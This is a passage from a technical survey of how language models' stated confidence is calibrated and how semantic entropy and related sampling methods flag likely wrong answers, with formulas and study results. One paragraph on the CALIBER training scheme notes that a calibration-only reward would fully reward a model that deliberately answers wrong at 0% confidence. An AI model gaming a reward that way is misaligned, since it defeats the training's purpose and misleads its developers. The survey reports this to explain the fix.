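Results on other tests are more mixed. Mbacke and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, an older model, was badly miscalibrated on SimpleQA. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google three times each on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions concern facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing among the four options and stating 25% every time gives an expected Brier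 score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so overconfidence is not universal among recent models. More reasoning seemed to help up to a point. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. But Brier scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so part of these differences may reflect how many questions the model got right at each setting.

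A small company's audit shows that how well stated confidence matches accuracy depends on the task. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models an easy 102-item chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both got 97.1% right. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean stated confidence was 97.9%, close to its accuracy, while Fable 5's was too low at 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% on average but got 84.3% right. On 41 harder questions about financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy dropped to 82.9%, even when the folder contained only the relevant files. If it still stated 98% on such questions, it would be overconfident by 15 points, despite appearing well calibrated on the quiz. Apart from HLE, none of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

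### Good ranking with bad calibration, and the reverse

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model gave each one a probability of success and then attempted it. After an audit, 87 conjectures remained. The mean stated probability was 61.7%, but the model resolved nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.093 that a constant forecast of 10.3% would have scored.

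The ranking was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved four of the 17 conjectures to which it had given 0.75 or more (24%), and five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the highest-ranked conjectures, though the stated probabilities are unreliable. With only nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.1, so the ranking could be much better or worse than this estimate. The model also selected the problems by its own confidence, which favours problems it had overrated. It made these forecasts before the work began, which is harder than judging a finished answer.

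Overstating every confidence does not lower a model's AUROC if the order of the confidences stays the same. One plausible explanation for overstated but well-ordered confidences is that a model can distinguish harder problems from easier ones without an accurate estimate of how often it fails at each level of difficulty. It would need a record of its own successes and failures to make that estimate. Labelled answers provide this record, so recalibration can correct the stated confidences when they already rank answers well.

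In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that one model's stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones on the benchmark where it was less well calibrated. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics and then asked for its confidence. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems with ten attempts each, it was right 43% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 96%. ECE was 0.498, but AUROC was 0.877. Small differences near the top of the scale, such as 90% against 99%, were apparently enough to separate most right answers from wrong ones. On the easier MATH500, ECE was 0.059, but AUROC was 0.548, barely above chance.

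In an extreme case from Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the GSM8K problems and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was an excellent 0.064, but its stated confidence gave no information about which answers were wrong.

Round numbers make ranking worse because they produce ties. Suppose a model states 100% confidence for all its right answers and for four out of five wrong ones. Every answer below 100% is then wrong, but AUROC is only 0.6 because 80% of comparisons between a right and a wrong answer are ties. Recalibration can't break these ties because it adjusts all answers with the same stated confidence in the same way.

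### Wording and missing numbers

A model's stated confidence depends on how the user asks for it. The clearest example is again o3. Han and colleagues found that it got 97% of GSM8K right, but its mean confidence was only 84% and its calibration error was 24%. They then changed one line of the prompt to ask o3 to explain its confidence score as well as its answer. The error fell to 9%, even though o3 did not supply the explanations, and accuracy did not change. The same change did not affect the calibration of the other three OpenAI models they tested.

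Xiong and colleagues compared five kinds of prompt and found that none was best overall. Asking in a separate session whether the answer was right gave the most consistent gains for GPT-4, and asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning often reduced ECE, but mainly because the models got more answers right while their confidences stayed between 80% and 100%. Asking for confidence separately does not always help. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for one guess on SciQ, ECE was 0.234 if the confidence came with the answer and 0.340 if they asked for it afterwards. Calibration therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so anyone who changes the prompt needs to measure it again.

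Models sometimes give no usable confidence number. On ConfidenceBench, some OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models declined to answer questions about the exact wording of well-known books, mostly on copyright grounds. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each refusal or unreadable response as a random answer with 25% confidence. Excluding these responses would have inflated the scores of models that refuse most often on hard questions.

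The MATH500 result for Qwen3-8B shows how large this effect can be. Ni and colleagues calculated accuracy from all responses, but ECE only from those with a valid confidence. Accuracy was 85.2% and mean confidence 99.7%, a gap of 14.5 points, but ECE was only 5.9 points. ECE can never be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy on the same answers, so the responses with a valid confidence must have been right at least 93.8% of the time. At least 9% of all responses therefore had no valid confidence, and these were wrong much more often than the rest. In a deployed system, a missing confidence would be a reason to check the answer.

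### Training a model to state better confidences

A provider can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. At the AI company Cohere, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026, *CALIBER*) trained two of the company's models, of 7 and 30 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. It produces several responses to each question, and the training compares the first confidence with the share of those responses that are right, and the second with whether that particular answer is right. If five of eight responses are right, the target for the first confidence is 0.625 in all eight, while the target for the second is 1 in the five right ones and 0 in the other three.

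Both confidences earn a reward of 1 minus the squared error. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected reward for the second confidence is

$$1 - (p - q)^2 - q(1 - q)$$

As with the Brier score, stating the true probability of being right gives the highest average score. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% scores 0.79 on average, while stating 100% scores 0.70.

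The formula also gives the full reward of 1 to a model that deliberately answers wrong and states 0% confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the same point about calibration error, which is zero for a model that is always wrong and always states 0%. CALIBER fixes this by adding a separate reward for right answers. In the example, an honest attempt then earns 1.49 on average, while a deliberate mistake still earns 1. A small further reward for following the required format discourages the model from leaving out its confidence.

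On BigMathDigits, a set of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's ECE was 52.5% lower than with the best rival method that trains a single confidence. The gain partly carried over to other subjects. CALIBER had the lowest ECE and Brier score on TriviaQA and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but was only competitive on SimpleQA. Because these results compare CALIBER with other ways of training the same models, they don't show that its confidences would be accurate on a new task. The results also come from a provider testing its own, fairly small models.

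Such training can reduce accuracy. The CALIBER model stayed within 2.1 percentage points of the most accurate alternative, but Ni and colleagues found larger losses with two earlier methods that reward calibration during reinforcement learning. On five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B was 9.9 points less accurate with one method and 5.0 points less accurate with the other than when they trained it for accuracy alone and used a separate small network to estimate its confidence. That network uses the model's internal activity and does not improve the confidence that the model itself states.

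Outsiders can do neither to a closed model, because both require access to its weights or internal activity. But they can change the prompt, or collect labelled answers and use them to recalibrate the model's stated confidence.

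## Semantic entropy: sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

Outsiders can also ask the model the same question several times and compare its answers. A model that has no reliable answer often gives a different one each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such answers confabulations, meaning claims that are wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes names KRAS G12D instead.

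Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as the same answer, and then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups.

### The algorithm

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy. For each question, the method first samples $M$ answers from the target model, usually ten.

They then use entailment to find which answers mean the same thing. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Canberra, founded in 1913" entails "Canberra", but not the reverse, because "Canberra" leaves the date open. Two answers have the same meaning only if each entails the other.

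An entailment model makes these judgements. Kuhn and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, that was trained to classify the relation between two texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They put the question in front of each answer because "Canberra" entails "The capital of Australia is Canberra" only when it is read as a reply to "What is the capital of Australia?"

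The algorithm goes through the answers in order:

1. The first answer forms the first group.
2. The entailment model compares the next answer with the first member of each existing group, once in each direction.
3. If it finds entailment in both directions, the answer joins that group.
4. If the answer matches no group, it starts a new one.

Ten answers need 18 entailment judgements if they all agree and 90 if they all differ. Comparing each answer only with a group's first member assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. This is true of meanings, but an imperfect model's judgements do not always follow it, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but rarely saw it cause problems.

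The last step is to calculate the entropy over the groups. If token probabilities are available, the probability of a group $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the strings $s$ in it, given the question $x$:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

In the earlier example, the model answered "Canberra" in three different wordings, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.2, and "Sydney" with a probability of 0.2. The entropy over these four strings is 1.36. Grouping them by meaning gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 and Sydney 0.2, which reduces the entropy to 0.50.

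A sample contains only some of the strings a model could write, so the group probabilities do not add up to 1. Farquhar and colleagues divide each group's probability by the sum of them all. They also replace each string's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers don't count for less. They admit this has little theoretical justification, though it worked well in their preliminary experiments.

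The 2023 version instead averaged $-\ln P$ over the groups with equal weight. For two groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, this average is 1.20, while the entropy is 0.33. OATML, the researchers' group at Oxford, reports in its blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that weighting by probability gave much better results, and that software bugs had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

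The discrete version does not need token probabilities. It replaces a group's probability with its share of the sample, where $n_c$ is the number of answers in group $c$:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{discrete}}(x) = -\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{M}\,\ln\frac{n_c}{M}$$

Suppose that seven of ten answers name Canberra, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

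Entropy here is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings give $\ln 10$, or 2.30. If the seven Canberra answers all have different wordings and the two Sydney answers are identical, the entropy over exact strings is 2.16, which is close to the maximum even though most of the answers agree.

Semantic entropy is an uncertainty score, so a user who wants a confidence has to recalibrate it on labelled answers.

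### The first experiment

Kuhn and colleagues tested the version that uses token probabilities on four models from Meta's open OPT family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. In CoQA, the model answers questions about a passage it is given.

With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Entropy without grouping, also adjusted for length, scored 0.80 and 0.75, so grouping improved the ranking only slightly. On TriviaQA, the ten samples contained 1.9 different meanings on average when the model's main answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Counting the meaning groups alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA.

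These results depend on a word-overlap rule that marked an answer right if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. Santilli and colleagues later showed that such rules can favour uncertainty scores that depend on answer length. In a hand check, this rule matched human judgement for 96% of the answers on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA, so label errors probably affected the CoQA result more.

A sampling temperature of 0.5 worked best. Lower temperatures produced answers too similar to reveal uncertainty, and higher ones produced worse answers. At 1.5, many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and the entailment model classified only 61% of a hand-checked sample correctly.

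### The 2024 study

Farquhar and colleagues ran the best-known test of semantic entropy. Their six target models are now of historical interest: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. The questions came from five datasets:

- TriviaQA, on trivia
- SQuAD, on the content of Wikipedia articles
- BioASQ, on the life sciences
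- NQ-Open, from real Google searches
- SVAMP, elementary mathematics in words

The researchers used 400 test questions from each and left out any accompanying passages, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages.

Each model answered in one short sentence. It gave a main answer at a temperature of 0.1 and ten more at a temperature of 1, and the researchers calculated the entropy from those ten. GPT-3.5 served as the entailment model, and GPT-4 compared the main answer with the reference answer. The table shows AUROC averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

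| Method | Access and labels it needs | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Token probabilities and up to 20 labelled examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy (no grouping) | Token probabilities | 0.691 |
| Supervised probe | Internal activity and labelled examples | 0.687 |

The discrete version needs only the sampled text, so black-box users can apply it, and it performed about as well as the version that uses token probabilities.

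P(True) is stronger here than in its simplest form because the model also receives the ten sampled answers before it judges the main one. The supervised probe is a logistic regression that uses the model's last-layer activations to predict whether the answer is right. It did worse still when the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. Semantic entropy does not learn from labelled answers, so it has no training dataset that could differ from users' questions.

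Semantic entropy had a consistent advantage across model families and sizes, with averages between 0.78 and 0.81. But P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and the researchers suggested it might become more competitive for very capable models. They did not compare semantic entropy with stated confidence on these datasets. In Ilia and Aziz's later test with human labels, stated confidence was the best of seven methods for Llama 3.1 on TriviaQA, so the 2024 ranking may not hold for newer models.

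Farquhar and colleagues used rejection accuracy to measure how much a user gains when the system refuses to answer uncertain questions, which AUROC does not show. Rejection accuracy is the accuracy on the questions that remain after the system rejects the most uncertain ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the 20 most uncertain include 15 of its mistakes. Rejecting those 20 leaves 55 right answers out of 80, which raises accuracy from 60% to 69%. The area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC) summarises the accuracy at every cut-off. Unlike AUROC, it depends strongly on the model's original accuracy, so it is best for comparing methods on the same model.

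On average over the five datasets, both versions of semantic entropy had a higher AURAC than all the other methods, so a system that used them to decide when to abstain would have answered more accurately. This suggests that many of these models' errors were confabulations, because semantic entropy cannot detect a mistake that the model repeats in every sample.

### Long texts from GPT-4

A paragraph can contain many claims, some right and some wrong, so a single entropy for the whole text would not be much use. Regenerating it sentence by sentence does not work either, because one version of a sentence may describe a person's family and another their career. The two versions then differ in meaning without disagreeing about any fact.

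Farquhar and colleagues solved this by turning each claim back into questions. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but are not widely covered online. At the time, GPT-4 did not return token probabilities, so they used the discrete version and worked from text alone. The procedure had five steps:

1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims.
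2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer, without giving the answer away.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The entailment model groups the three new answers together with the original claim, which gives one entropy per question.
5. The average of the six entropies is the uncertainty score of the claim.

For the claim "She studied chemistry in Leeds", the questions might include "What subject did she study?" and "Where did she go to university?" If GPT-4 answers "chemistry" every time but names three different cities, the entropy is 0 for the first question and up to 1.39 for the second. Each claim requires 18 new answers, or 2,700 for the whole test.

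GPT-4 sometimes replied that the information was not available. Several such replies would agree, which could make the model look certain. The researchers therefore assigned the maximum uncertainty to any question where more than half of the answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not provided".

The researchers labelled the 150 claims by hand and found that 45 were false. Discrete semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC and AURAC than two alternatives. The first was to ask GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The second was a version of P(True) that also works from text alone. For this version, the researchers asked the true-or-false question ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as the probability.

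Semantic entropy gave the highest accuracy when the system rejected fewer than 20% of the claims, but P(True) was slightly better beyond that point. With 45 false claims, an AUROC of around 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.05, or more if errors cluster within biographies, so the test can detect only fairly large differences between methods. The researchers say the main source of errors was the question-writing step, because some questions missed the point of the claim.

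### How grouping goes wrong

The 2024 paper includes an example in which semantic entropy flagged a correct answer. The question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of Llama 2 70B's answers gave the date as 1 October 1998, and another gave only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the algorithm put them in separate groups. The difference probably didn't matter here, since the reference answer was "1998".

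The opposite error, grouping answers that should be separate, also occurs. According to OATML, one system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. The terms may be close enough in another context, but only "brain" is right here.

Splitting a group raises the entropy and merging two groups lowers it. In the example with groups of seven, two and one answers, splitting the seven into four and three raises the entropy from 0.80 to 1.28. Merging the Canberra and Sydney answers instead lowers it from 0.80 to 0.33.

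Hand checks have found that the entailment model is usually right about short answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 cases each from TriviaQA and CoQA and measured accuracies of 92.7% and about 95%, respectively. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports 94% accuracy for answers by Llama 3.1 8B to 100 questions from Natural Questions. Most of the errors were refusals that the entailment model had put into separate groups because their wording differed. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports that 8% of 200 merged pairs of short answers clearly should not have been merged.

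Small error rates in comparing answers add up over a sample. Suppose ten answers all mean the same thing, and each of the other nine is compared with the first. If each comparison independently has a 93% chance of being right, all ten end up in one group only about half the time. Otherwise the entropy is above zero, even though the answers don't differ in meaning.

Longer answers make the problem worse. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), several answers correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital but added different invented details, such as false statistics. A short answer doesn't entail the extra claims in a longer one, so the entropy was near its maximum. Extracting a brief answer from each response before comparing them fixed this, but the entropy then reflects only how sure the model is of the capital and can't reveal the invented details.

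The same project also tried including the question, placing each answer in a template with the labels "Question" and "Answer". The entailment model then failed to classify even nearly identical answers as equivalent, probably because it had not been trained on this format. Kuhn and colleagues included the question with good results, so the exact format seems to matter.

### Choosing the entailment model

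Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment in their single-sentence experiment, and its judgements agreed well with human raters. In their biography experiment they used DeBERTa, which led to a higher AUROC on the training data but tended to miss equivalent answers. To compensate, they relaxed the rule and counted two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

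Under the relaxed rule, "1 October 1998" and "1998" would go in the same group. But "3 October 1998" would also match "1998", so a group that starts with "1998" can contain two contradictory dates. No rule of this kind can determine how much precision a question requires.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* tests how much the choice of comparison model matters. Standard entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital. Ordinary embeddings had the opposite weakness, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs made up of a correct answer and a copy with only the key fact changed.

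They therefore trained their own embedding model. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions from NQ-Open several times, and a judge model marked each answer right or wrong. They trained the embedding model to place two right answers to the same question close together, since these should mean the same thing, and to place a right answer and a wrong one further apart. The model's input is the question together with an answer, and two answers go into the same group if their similarity is above 0.5.

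They kept the entropy formula and replaced only the comparison model. Over 18 combinations of small open models and datasets, half of which involved questions about images, the mean AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726. The gains were largest on two text datasets:

| Dataset | AUROC with standard entailment model | AUROC with new comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.577 | 0.840 |
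| WebQuestions | 0.488 | 0.719 |
| HotpotQA | 0.674 | 0.725 |

Calibration also improved with the new comparison model. The researchers used held-out answers to convert the entropies into confidences, and ECE then averaged 0.14 over the six datasets, compared with 0.19 with the old model.

The choice of entailment model can therefore determine whether semantic entropy works at all, since a score of 0.488 on WebQuestions is no better than guessing. The 0.610 comes from a smaller, specialised entailment model, so it is less clear how much the new comparison model would improve on a capable language model such as GPT-3.5, which the 2024 study used. The new model was also trained on labelled answers, although not from the test datasets, and so loses part of the original appeal of semantic entropy, which needs no labels.

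### Tests in medicine

In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on more than 1,600 questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions came from a private database, so GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen them in training. The researchers rewrote them from multiple-choice to short free-text questions. GPT-4o answered each question ten times and got about half of them right.

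Discrete semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.75, almost the same as the 0.76 for the version that uses token probabilities. Perplexity scored 0.62. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 reduced the discrete version's AUROC to 0.67. Some newer commercial models fix the temperature at 1, a setting that suited GPT-4o in this test but not OPT in the first experiment.

The way the researchers labelled answers probably favours semantic entropy. They counted an answer as right if it and the reference entailed each other, the same test used to form the groups. An answer with extra detail can fail this test against both the other sampled answers and the reference, which raises the entropy and gets the answer labelled wrong. They also marked a question wrong whenever two or more groups tied for the largest. When all ten answers differ in meaning, each forms its own group and they all tie, so questions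 with the highest possible entropy were always marked wrong.

Three specialists then checked the grouping for 105 of the questions. It was fully correct for only 30% of them, meaning that no two groups shared a meaning and no group mixed answers with different meanings. This standard is strict, because a single misplaced answer among the ten for each question counts as a failure.

Semantic entropy nevertheless reached an AUROC of 0.97 against the specialists' labels. The specialists judged the largest group to be right in 90% of the questions where all ten answers formed one group, but in only 11% of those with two groups and almost none with more. This drop explains the high AUROC, but it is odd, because in questions with three groups the specialists accepted half of the lowest-perplexity answers and none of the largest groups. They may have rejected a group if any answer in it was wrong.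 The 0.75 is a safer guide to how well the method would work on other questions, and even that may be too high.

In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) used the method to decide which questions about medical images a model should answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each answered 706 questions 15 times at a temperature of 1, and each grouped its own answers. A medical student trained by two senior radiologists checked whether the main answers were right, and the radiologists decided the doubtful cases.

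The researchers calculated entropy with base-10 logarithms and rejected questions with entropy above 0.3 (0.69 nats). This threshold is fairly lenient: a question still passes if nine answers name one finding and six name another. GPT-4o was right on 51.7% of all questions and on 76.3% of the 334 that passed. The filter removed 262 of the 341 wrong answers and 110 of the 365 right ones.

Much of this improvement came from rejecting one difficult type of question. One of the two datasets had 125 questions each on the type of scan, the imaging plane, the organ and the abnormality. GPT-4o got only 13.6% of the abnormality questions right, and the filter rejected all but 11 of the 125. Accuracy on the whole dataset rose from 59.0% to 79.0%, with 305 questions left. Rejecting every abnormality question and no others would have raised it to 74.1%, with 375 questions left. Within the other three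 types, the filter raised accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points.

The questions in the other dataset asked for a diagnosis, which is closer to what a radiologist would want from such a system. Only 29 of the 206 questions passed the filter. GPT-4o got 14 of those right (48.3%), compared with 34.0% without the filter, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The threshold also worked differently for the two models. GPT-4.1 varied its answers less, so 499 of its 706 questions passed. Based on the figures for the two datasets, its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 68.3%. A threshold that suits one model can therefore be too strict or too lenient for its successor. Wienholt and colleagues recommend using labelled questions to set the threshold separately for each model.

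*Mind the Gap* (2025) reported less favourable results from another medical test, which applied semantic entropy to GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini on questions from a range of specialties. The models were accurate and the confidence estimates well calibrated, but the method was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, sometimes worse than with smaller open models. The good calibration may partly reflect the high accuracy. The poor separation would make sense if a more accurate model's remaining errors are mostly ones it repeats in every sample.

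## Similarity scores without groups, and corrections for few samples

Semantic entropy depends on a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing, which discards information about how similar they are. A small difference in similarity can decide whether two answers count as identical or completely different. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) gives the example of a question about which city had Zeus as its patron god, where the answers "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor entirely different.

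Ten samples also include only some of the answers a model might give, so entropy calculated from them tends to be too low even if the grouping is perfect.

### A soft count of meanings

Lin and colleagues keep the similarities as numbers between 0 and 1. An entailment model compares every pair of answers in both directions, and the average of the two entailment probabilities is their similarity. These similarities form a matrix $W$. The sum of row $i$ is the degree $d_i$, which is the total similarity of answer $i$ to all the answers, including itself. If $D$ is a matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and $I$ is the identity matrix, the normalised graph Laplacian is

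$$L = I - D^{-1/2}\,W D^{-1/2}$$

The eigenvalues of $L$ show how far the answers fall into separate clusters. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it does not change.) If every similarity is 0 or 1, the number of eigenvalues equal to 0 is the number of clusters. Weak links between clusters push some of these eigenvalues slightly above 0. The eigenvalue score adds up how far each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ lies below 1, where $M$ is the number of answers:

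$$U = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \max(0,\ 1 - \lambda_k)$$

Suppose a model gives three answers, of which the first two are equivalent and the third is unrelated. If each answer's similarity to itself is 1, then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0 and 1, so the score is 2, the number of meanings. If the third answer instead has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the others, the score is 1.3. *Position* (2026) also interprets the score as an effective number of clusters and argues that such uncertainty methods are just unsupervised clustering.

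If no eigenvalue is above 1 and each self-similarity is 1, the score is the sum of $1/d_i$ over the answers. Seven equivalent answers that resemble no others each contribute one seventh, so together they count as one meaning. The score therefore does not depend on how common each meaning is. Ten answers split between two meanings score 2 whether the split is nine to one or five to five, although the entropies are 0.33 and 0.69 respectively.

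The degrees also provide a score for each answer. Dividing $d_i$ by the number of answers gives the answer's average similarity to the whole sample. In the earlier example, where seven answers named Canberra, two named Sydney and one named Melbourne, this average is 0.7 for a Canberra answer and 0.1 for the Melbourne one. Entropy gives all ten answers the same uncertainty, although a user who received "Melbourne" has more reason to doubt the answer than one who received "Canberra".

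Lin and colleagues tested these scores on TriviaQA, CoQA and Natural Questions, with 20 answers per question from GPT-3.5 and three open models. On TriviaQA, Meta's first LLaMA model was right 61% of the time. For that model, the area under the rejection accuracy curve was 0.850 for the eigenvalue score, 0.788 for a plain count of meaning groups and 0.792 for semantic entropy with token probabilities. A perfect ranking would have scored 0.870. For Llama 2 on the same dataset, semantic entropy scored slightly higher than the eigenvalue score, 0.940 to 0.931. The study appears to have used the flawed 2023 version of semantic entropy, so it may overstate the advantage of graded similarity.

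### Which similarity to use

The way Lin and colleagues measured similarity affected the results more than the formula they applied to it. Measuring similarity by entailment worked better than measuring it by lack of contradiction. One model, asked why the plague in Athens was so devastating, gave ten answers that included "a large flock of birds", "Soldiers returning from battle" and "because they were". These hardly contradict each other, so the contradiction-based score indicated little uncertainty, although most of the answers were poor.

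Embeddings also give graded similarities, although they often don't reflect a changed fact. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, embedded a small model's reasoning on multiple-choice questions. For a single question, the similarities between different groups of samples all lay between 0.88 and 0.99, because the question's content dominated the embeddings. Ten texts with similarities in this range would have an eigenvalue score between 1.01 and 1.12, whether or not they reached the same answer. Subtracting the question's average embedding widened the range of similarities to between −0.68 and 0.64.

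In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) multiply an embedding similarity by an entailment score and take the square root, so a pair needs a high value on both measures to count as similar. For example, an embedding similarity of 0.9 and an entailment score of 0.1 give 0.3.

### Kernel language entropy

*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) combines graded similarity with entropy, so that the size of each cluster matters too. An entailment model labels each pair of answers in both directions. Each entailment label adds 1 to the pair's weight, each neutral label adds 0.5, and each contradiction label adds nothing.

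They then calculate a heat kernel, $e^{-tL}$, this time with the simpler Laplacian $L = D - W$. It describes how much heat placed on one answer would reach each of the others through the graph after a time $t$. After rescaling, each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix $K$ is $1/M$, and its eigenvalues $\mu_i$ add up to 1. Kernel language entropy is

$$\mathrm{KLE} = -\mathrm{Tr}(K \ln K) = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mu_i \ln \mu_i$$

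Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula is ordinary entropy with eigenvalues in place of group shares. If $K$ contains $1/M$ for every equivalent pair and 0 for every other pair, its nonzero eigenvalues are the group shares. In the example with groups of seven, two and one, these are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.80, the same as discrete semantic entropy.

The method therefore differs from semantic entropy only when some answers are partly similar. For the three answers above, a kernel equal to $W/3$ gives an entropy of 0.64. If the third answer has similarity 0.5 to the others, the entropy falls to 0.52, while semantic entropy stays at 0.64 as long as the third answer remains in its own group.

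Nikitin and colleagues tested 12 models on the five datasets from the 2024 semantic entropy study, with ten samples per question. The largest model was Llama 2 70B Chat, for which the AUROCs were:

| Dataset | Discrete semantic entropy | P(True) | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| SQuAD | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| SVAMP | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
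| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Kernel language entropy needs no token probabilities, so black-box users can apply it. It beat discrete semantic entropy by an average of 0.09 for this model but only about 0.04 for Falcon 40B. The half weight for neutral pairs may be a weakness, because it makes unrelated answers like those about Athens look partly similar. Mbacke and colleagues point out that neither this method nor the scores of Lin and colleagues produce probabilities.

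### What ten samples miss

A meaning that the model expresses 10% of the time has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten samples, and one that it expresses 5% of the time has a 60% chance. Missing meanings lower the estimated entropy. For example, if a model names Canberra with probability 0.8 and Sydney with probability 0.2, the true entropy is 0.50, but estimates from ten samples average 0.44.

Discrete semantic entropy computed from few samples is too low, and the shortfall is larger when there are many possible meanings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared estimates from ten samples with a reference value from 100 samples. For Llama 3.1 8B on the life-science questions of BioASQ, the root-mean-square error was 1.3 nats, more than half of the highest value that ten samples can give. Semantic entropy computed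 with token probabilities was also too low with ten samples.

The simplest remedy is the Miller-Madow correction, which adds $(G-1)/(2M)$ to the entropy, where $G$ is the number of meanings in the sample. In the example with groups of seven, two and one, it raises the entropy by $2/20 = 0.1$, from 0.80 to 0.90 nats. Sakai and colleagues use this correction for sets of eight sampled answers.

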